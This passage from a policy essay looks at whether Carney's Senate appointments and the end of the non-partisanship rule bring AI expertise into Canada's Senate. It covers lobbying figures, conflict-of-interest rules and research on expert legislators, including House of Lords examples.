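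The Senate's record partly supports the critics. From 2011 to 2015, when Conservatives controlled both houses, the Senate amended one of the 106 government bills that the Commons sent it. Heard attributes this to strict party discipline. But when Liberals controlled both houses, from 1997 to 2004, senators in most sessions amended about a tenth of the bills they could. Partisan senators will evidently amend their own party's bills if its leaders let them.

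Carney's appointees have no such leaders. The Liberals still have no Senate caucus, and noahzon saw no sign of one returning. In January, iPolitics' *Carney's Senate representative doesn't expect major changes to independent appointment process* (2026) reported that Pierre Moreau, who guides the government's bills through the Senate, expected Carney to keep Trudeau's independence reforms. He was partly right, since the Board and the independent groups survived but the non-partisanship criterion did not.

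Carney's appointees would also fall far short of a majority in the 105-seat Senate, even if he filled all 18 seats due to be empty by August 2027. He would then have appointed 22 senators. CJME counted 80 Trudeau appointees among the senators sitting in July.

Carney wouldn't need a majority to influence committees, though. Two or three reliable government supporters could change committee votes as close as some of those on C-22, even without affecting any final vote. Critics who want to know whether the Senate is becoming easier to manage should therefore watch which committees his appointees join.

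### Does the removal help AI experts?

Joan Petrie, the hypothetical professor from Waterloo, gains nothing from the end of the rule because she has never belonged to a party and would have met the old requirement. She may be slightly worse off, because some of her rivals will now find it easier to apply.

One of those rivals might be a party's former digital director who built software to predict how people vote. The old rule didn't exclude him for that work, but he would have had to disclose it and persuade the Board that he would be non-partisan from then on. He could hardly have persuaded the Board of that honestly if he still raised money for the party and planned to continue. He can apply now, provided he convinces the Board that he is independent in some other sense.

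Ending the non-partisanship rule opens the Senate to a few more people with AI expertise, all of them active partisans. The change made no difference to Pitfield, whom Carney chose personally, and the government never claimed it would bring technical knowledge to the Senate.

Partisan experts could still be useful, because ministers are more likely to take their calls. But they would be a poor choice to tell the committee that the government's AI bill is based on a mistake. An independent specialist could do that more comfortably, and Carney could appoint one under either the old rule or the new one.

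### Lobbying of senators

Independence also has drawbacks. Lori Turnbull told CJME that lobbying of senators was "way higher" than it had ever been, because a senator without a party is more likely to propose an amendment and so is worth persuading. She worried that particular industries would quickly take advantage of this and that conflicts of interest might follow. McCallion cites research by Bridgman that found lobbyists disproportionately target independents.

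Lobbying of senators began to grow under Trudeau. Registered lobbyists reported fewer than 500 contacts a year with senators between 2011 and 2016. In 2018–19 they reported 1,503, according to figures Heard took from a report by the Government Representative's Office (2019). Jim Munson, a Liberal senator since 2003, told Maclean's that it was "open season in the Senate".

More recent numbers come from the *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) of the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying, the federal lobbying regulator, and from its report for the year before. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

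| Year (April to March) | Reports naming senators | All reports | Senators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 1,503 | 23,378 | 6.4% |
| 2024–25 | 1,538 | 31,096 | 4.9% |
| 2025–26 | 1,845 | 39,879 | 4.6% |

Turnbull is right that the total is the highest in these figures. Lobbyists began paying more attention to the Senate after 2016, but since 2018–19 lobbying of senators has grown by 23%, while all federal lobbying has grown by 71%. Members of the Commons appeared in 13,752 reports in the latest year, more than seven times as many as senators.

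The figures cover only spoken communications arranged in advance, so they leave out emails and chance conversations. In January 2026 the regulator lowered the threshold for companies and organisations to register their own lobbyists from 32 to eight hours of work in four weeks. This probably added some reports at the end of the year. All the figures predate Carney's appointments.

Lobbying isn't always harmful. Grant Mitchell, one of the most lobbied senators of 2018, was steering two complicated bills through the Senate and thought it naive to refuse to meet lobbyists. A senator with no technical staff could learn a lot from an AI company's engineers, if she also hears from people the company doesn't pay. Heard worries that the public can't follow the results. Lobbyists report which senators they meet, but most amendments pass by voice vote, so outsiders can't tell whether a senator then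 supported the change the lobbyist wanted.

The two main criticisms of Carney are awkward to hold together. Party discipline would make senators easier for a government to control than independents are, but it would also give industries less reason to lobby them one at a time.

### Senators with business interests

People usually gain expertise in a strategic industry by working in it. An executive from an AI company might therefore arrive with shares, old colleagues in the industry and a sincere belief that regulation would ruin the business. A company also needs lobbyists less when one of its former executives sits on the relevant committee.

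Senators may keep outside jobs, businesses and directorships. The Senate's Ethics and Conflict of Interest Code requires a senator with a private interest in a matter before the chamber or her committee to declare it, then stay out of the debate and the vote. She must also disclose her interests to the Senate Ethics Officer, who publishes a summary.

The code generally doesn't count a matter that affects a broad class of people as a private interest, so it is better suited to a contract or a grant than to a general law. A privacy law covering every business in Canada probably wouldn't create a conflict for a senator who owned shares in one of them. A law on the most powerful AI models might apply to only a handful of companies, so owning shares in one could be a clear conflict.

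Withdrawing keeps a senator's conflict of interest from affecting the vote, but it also deprives the committee of her expertise. A senator chosen for her knowledge of AI companies would be least available for the bills that affect those companies most. She could avoid this by selling her shares and resigning her directorships before taking the seat, but she would still have old friendships and convictions, which no ethics code can require her to give up.

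Lobbying law restricts former public office holders, including senators, from lobbying for five years, but no similar rule keeps a lobbyist or executive from becoming a senator. The Board could ask applicants about investments and industry funding when it judges their independence, but the published criteria don't require this.

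## Does having experts as members improve a legislature's work on technology?

In defending his appointments, Carney assumes that senators who know a subject will improve the laws about it. Research on other legislatures shows that expert members influence their colleagues, and some have corrected bad wording in bills. There is much less evidence that the laws turn out better overall, and none of the main studies is about AI.

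An expert member can follow a problem for longer than an expert witness can. Suppose a bill requires companies to test an AI system once, before release. An engineer would know that companies keep changing their systems after release, so the test results might soon be out of date. She could point this out as a witness, but her testimony would end after an hour or so. If she were a member, she could also check whether an amendment to fix the problem still worked after it was reworded.

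### Why colleagues listen to experts

Legislators seem to get further with bills in their own field. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The CEL's 2023 Award for Best Publication on Effective Lawmaking* (2023) describes research by the political scientist Todd Makse on more than 68,000 bills from 42 US state legislatures. Makse found that bills on subjects such as health, education and agriculture progressed further when the subject matched the sponsor's profession. The advantage appeared in members' first terms and lasted throughout their careers. It especially helped members of the minority party, whose bills colleagues might otherwise have dismissed. It may therefore also help a senator without a party.

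But a bill can get further without being better. Legislators who are nurses may also choose modest health bills that would have passed anyway.

An experiment can avoid that second problem by keeping the proposal the same. In *Why parties can benefit from promoting occupational diversity in legislatures*, Costa and Pereira (2025) asked local politicians in Sweden about a telehealth reform and found that they were more likely to co-sign it when the colleague proposing it had relevant professional experience. In related experiments with German and American voters, Costa and Pereira found that good arguments did not make up for the lack of a relevant background.

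The Swedish politicians were responding to the proposer, since the reform didn't change. An expert senator would benefit from that trust whether proposing a good amendment or confidently proposing a bad one.

Fong's *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* examines members of the US Congress who joined a new committee partway through a session and so began to learn its subjects. Fong compared voting before and after these moves, using similar legislators as a control. Colleagues who already worked closely with a new committee member began to vote with them more often on the committee's subjects, even across party lines. Fong estimated that taking cues from colleagues in this way accounts for a substantial proportion of all congressional voting decisions.

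These members gained expertise by serving on a committee, and the colleagues who followed their lead already trusted them. A newly appointed AI researcher knows the subject but lacks those relationships, while a long-serving senator can learn much of the subject on a relevant committee.

Other research found less benefit from professional backgrounds. Hansen and Treul (2024) examined how well members of US state legislatures advanced their bills and found no difference between those who had held office before and those who had not. Of the occupations they studied, only lawyers seemed more effective, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness*. This doesn't contradict Makse, because a doctor may do well with health bills without being a better legislator in general.

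New state senators who had served in the lower house, however, were more effective than other newcomers, which gives some support to Carney's choice of Martel.

### When insurers write insurance law

In the 1960s and 1970s, before most scholars took an interest in legislators' jobs, an insurance industry group collected national data on the occupations of US state legislators, including how many worked in insurance. In *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?*, Hansen, Carnes and Gray (2018) used data from 30 states to test whether legislators who worked in insurance make a difference.

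They first counted the insurance bills and amendments that each legislature considered in 2007, 2009 and 2011. The average was 516. In the simplest comparison, a legislature in which 5% of members had worked in insurance considered about 270 fewer than one with no insurers. After they allowed for the year and the total number of bills, the gap was 118 and no longer statistically significant. It grew to 472 when they also took account of party control, lobbying and the size of the local industry. In all three comparisons, legislatures with more insurers considered fewer insurance bills and amendments, but the estimates of the effect vary too much to give a good idea of its size.

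Fewer bills could mean that insurers in the legislature stopped badly designed rules, or that they protected their industry. The study's other findings suggest the second explanation. Former insurers played an outsized part in drafting insurance bills, and their bills tended to favour the industry more than their colleagues' did. In an article for the London School of Economics, the researchers called these differences small, and Jack Landry found no significant link in a working paper between electing more insurers and the industry's profits.

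Hansen and colleagues chose insurance because they thought they were most likely to find an effect there. AI resembles insurance in some ways, since the rules are technical and the companies are well organised. But AI expertise doesn't always come from working at a company. A university researcher or the head of a safety charity would bring a different point of view, and might hold it just as firmly.

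### What the House of Lords has gained

The British House of Lords is the closest comparison to the Senate. Most of its members were also appointed on a prime minister's recommendation, and they spend much of their time revising bills. Meg Russell, who directs University College London's Constitution Unit, told Prospect that members mostly make "sensible technical suggestions" and point out flaws, which then get fixed without anybody noticing.

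Since 2000 the House of Lords Appointments Commission has recommended people for the crossbenches, where peers who belong to no party sit. Anyone can apply. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work of the House of Lords Appointments Commission* (2025) records the commission's chair, Ruth Deech, saying that it sifts hundreds of CVs and references, then interviews perhaps half a dozen people in depth. She said it looks for a record of achievement, an understanding of how the Lords works, and a willingness to turn up and treat the seat as a job. Canada's Advisory Board can choose whether to interview its candidates.

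This process has brought at least one AI expert into the House of Lords. The House of Lords Appointments Commission's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) covers the fifteen months to March 2025, during which 379 people applied and two became peers on the commission's recommendation. They were Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who applies machine learning to health care, and Alexandra Freeman, an expert in communicating science and risk.

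The commission's main difficulty is that it has few places to fill. Over 25 years, more than 5,500 people applied and 76 became peers, according to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Peer pressure* (2025). That is about 1.4%, close to the estimated success rate for an average Ontario applicant to the Canadian Senate. Deech said that prime ministers once allowed the commission six appointments a year but had cut this to two. They also choose crossbenchers without the commission, including 16 of the 22 appointed between the start of 2020 and the report.

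Deech, speaking for herself, thought the crossbenches had too many retired civil servants and needed room for experts in fields such as engineering and AI. Canada could easily end up in the same position, with the prime minister passing over good specialists found by the board.

### An engineer in the chamber

Tarassenko's speeches on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Lord Tarassenko contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), show what an expert member can add. In December 2024 he supported an amendment on computer evidence. Courts in England and Wales had presumed since 1999 that computers work properly. Prosecutors relying on Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, had wrongly charged more than 900 people who ran local post offices.

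Tarassenko told peers that anyone who has written code knows large programs always contain errors. He added that developers routinely log those errors, and that Horizon's records, which the Post Office disclosed only after a court order in 2019, listed 218,000. A lawyer could have quoted that number, but Tarassenko could also explain from experience why the courts' presumption made no sense.

Later that day he spoke for an amendment that would make companies pay for access to valuable public data, such as the health service's patient records. He declared that he had spent 15 years developing algorithms to analyse such data. In January he added that companies based in Britain should get better terms. He knew the data well, but an engineer has no special authority on whether to favour British companies, which is a question of economic policy.

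Beeban Kidron, a crossbencher and former film director, led the biggest fight over AI in that bill. She wanted AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they use to train their models (Computing, *Lords Data Bill amendment challenge to government AI plans*). Peers backed her by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May 2025 (The DPO Centre, *House of Lords push back on DUA Bill amendments*, 2025). They reinstated the amendment after ministers had rejected it twice (Decision Marketing, *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*), but the bill became law that June without it. Kidron knew the people whose work the companies were using, which was as relevant to the bill as knowing how to train a model.

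Experts also have to speak in time. Robert Winston, a fertility scientist, sat silently through the committee stage of the same bill because he thought an amendment on scientific research was obviously wrong. He explained his objections only when the bill came back from the Commons, and said he regretted the delay.

### How expert is the Lords?

Researchers have questioned the Lords' reputation as a house of experts. Hugh Bochel and Andrew Defty interviewed a tenth of its members in 2008 and 2009, according to the University of Lincoln's *Legislators, Representatives and Experts*. Bochel later told a parliamentary committee that the chamber's expertise was "patchy" and, because members serve for life, partly "a diminishing resource". The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns against the present chamber, found in *House of Lords* that 27% of peers had worked mainly in elected politics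 before joining, which fits Bochel's description.

*House of Lords Reform and Expertise* (2012), by the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), is more favourable to expert members but also acknowledges their limits. In it, the science policy scholar James Wilsdon observes that scientists in the Lords seldom use their deep knowledge in daily business, and he quotes the astronomer Martin Rees: "We're all depressingly 'lay' outside our specialisms."

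CaSE's best example of influence is a change of a few words in a 2011 health bill. The bill told ministers and health bodies to "have regard to the need to promote" research. Peers from all sides objected that this was vague, and the final text changed it to "must promote". Such a change can matter for years, but one successful amendment doesn't show how often experts succeed.

### Other ways to bring in knowledge

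A peer quoted by CaSE thought outside witnesses were better than expert members, because committees could call people who were "red hot in their fields". A legislature can also hire or borrow researchers. Canada's Parliament has most of these arrangements in some form.

| Source of knowledge | Examples abroad | Canada's Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Science office | The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), since 1989; the US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | No separate office |
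| Research staff | The US Congressional Research Service, where CaSE counted about 70 science and technology researchers in 2012 | Library of Parliament analysts, who brief committees and help draft their reports |
| Placed fellows | Scientists in congressional offices since 1973; doctoral students at POST | Interns with members of the Commons, who need no scientific background |
| Witnesses | Most legislatures | 29 in the Senate social affairs committee's AI study |

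POST writes short, neutral briefings for both houses. The Office of Technology Assessment did longer studies for Congress, for roughly US$20 million a year, until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In 1983, for example, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from doing so, although the office was not the only critic.

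Appointing an expert to the Senate adds no expense, because somebody has to fill the seat anyway. A science office does add expense, but it can hire new people when the technology changes, and its staff can cover more subjects than one senator.

Members may not use scientific help when it is offered. After the UK's 2010 election, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) held its first introduction to scientific evidence for the 233 new MPs. According to the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), 25 people expressed an interest and fewer than half of them came.

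Advice about a particular bill seems to work better than general training. When the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed US state legislators on pending bills, they and the colleagues who shared their offices became more likely to co-sponsor those bills, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). In the Niskanen Center's *Can We Make Legislators More Effective?*, Mackenzie Dobson reported that training programmes did not make state legislators more effective than their untrained colleagues. Co-sponsoring a bill is much easier than getting one passed, so the two results may differ less than they appear to.

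Expert staff can advise many members, but a legislature has to keep them. In a 2025 study summarised by the political science website Poliscidata, Fong and two colleagues found that outside employers don't value expertise in government oversight enough to encourage many congressional staff to acquire it. AI expertise probably has the opposite problem, because companies pay so well for it that Parliament could train an analyst and soon lose her.

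### A few specialists among 105 senators

Five AI specialists would make up about 5% of the Senate, the same share as the insurers in Hansen and colleagues' example. If all five came from AI companies, they might well influence which rules senators considered in ways that favoured those companies. An engineer, a doctor who has used AI with patients and a former privacy regulator would be less likely to share blind spots.

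At least four Senate committees dealt with AI or related security questions in 2026, and one specialist senator is unlikely to have a vote on all of them. On the others, she would depend on colleagues who trusted her judgement, and Fong's results suggest that she would first have to work with them for a while. Her influence would probably be small in her first year, and greatest on technical clauses that the parties hadn't already fought over.

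Her knowledge would also become outdated. A researcher who joined the Senate in early 2022 would have done so before ChatGPT was released. Joan Petrie, at 48, could serve for 27 years. She could stay up to date by continuing her research, but like Tarassenko she might then have interests to declare, and the Senate's conflict-of-interest rules could keep her from voting on some matters.

Petrie would still know which witnesses to call and when an analyst's briefing was out of date. The other hundred senators would need those briefings even more than she would, because they would cast nearly all the votes.
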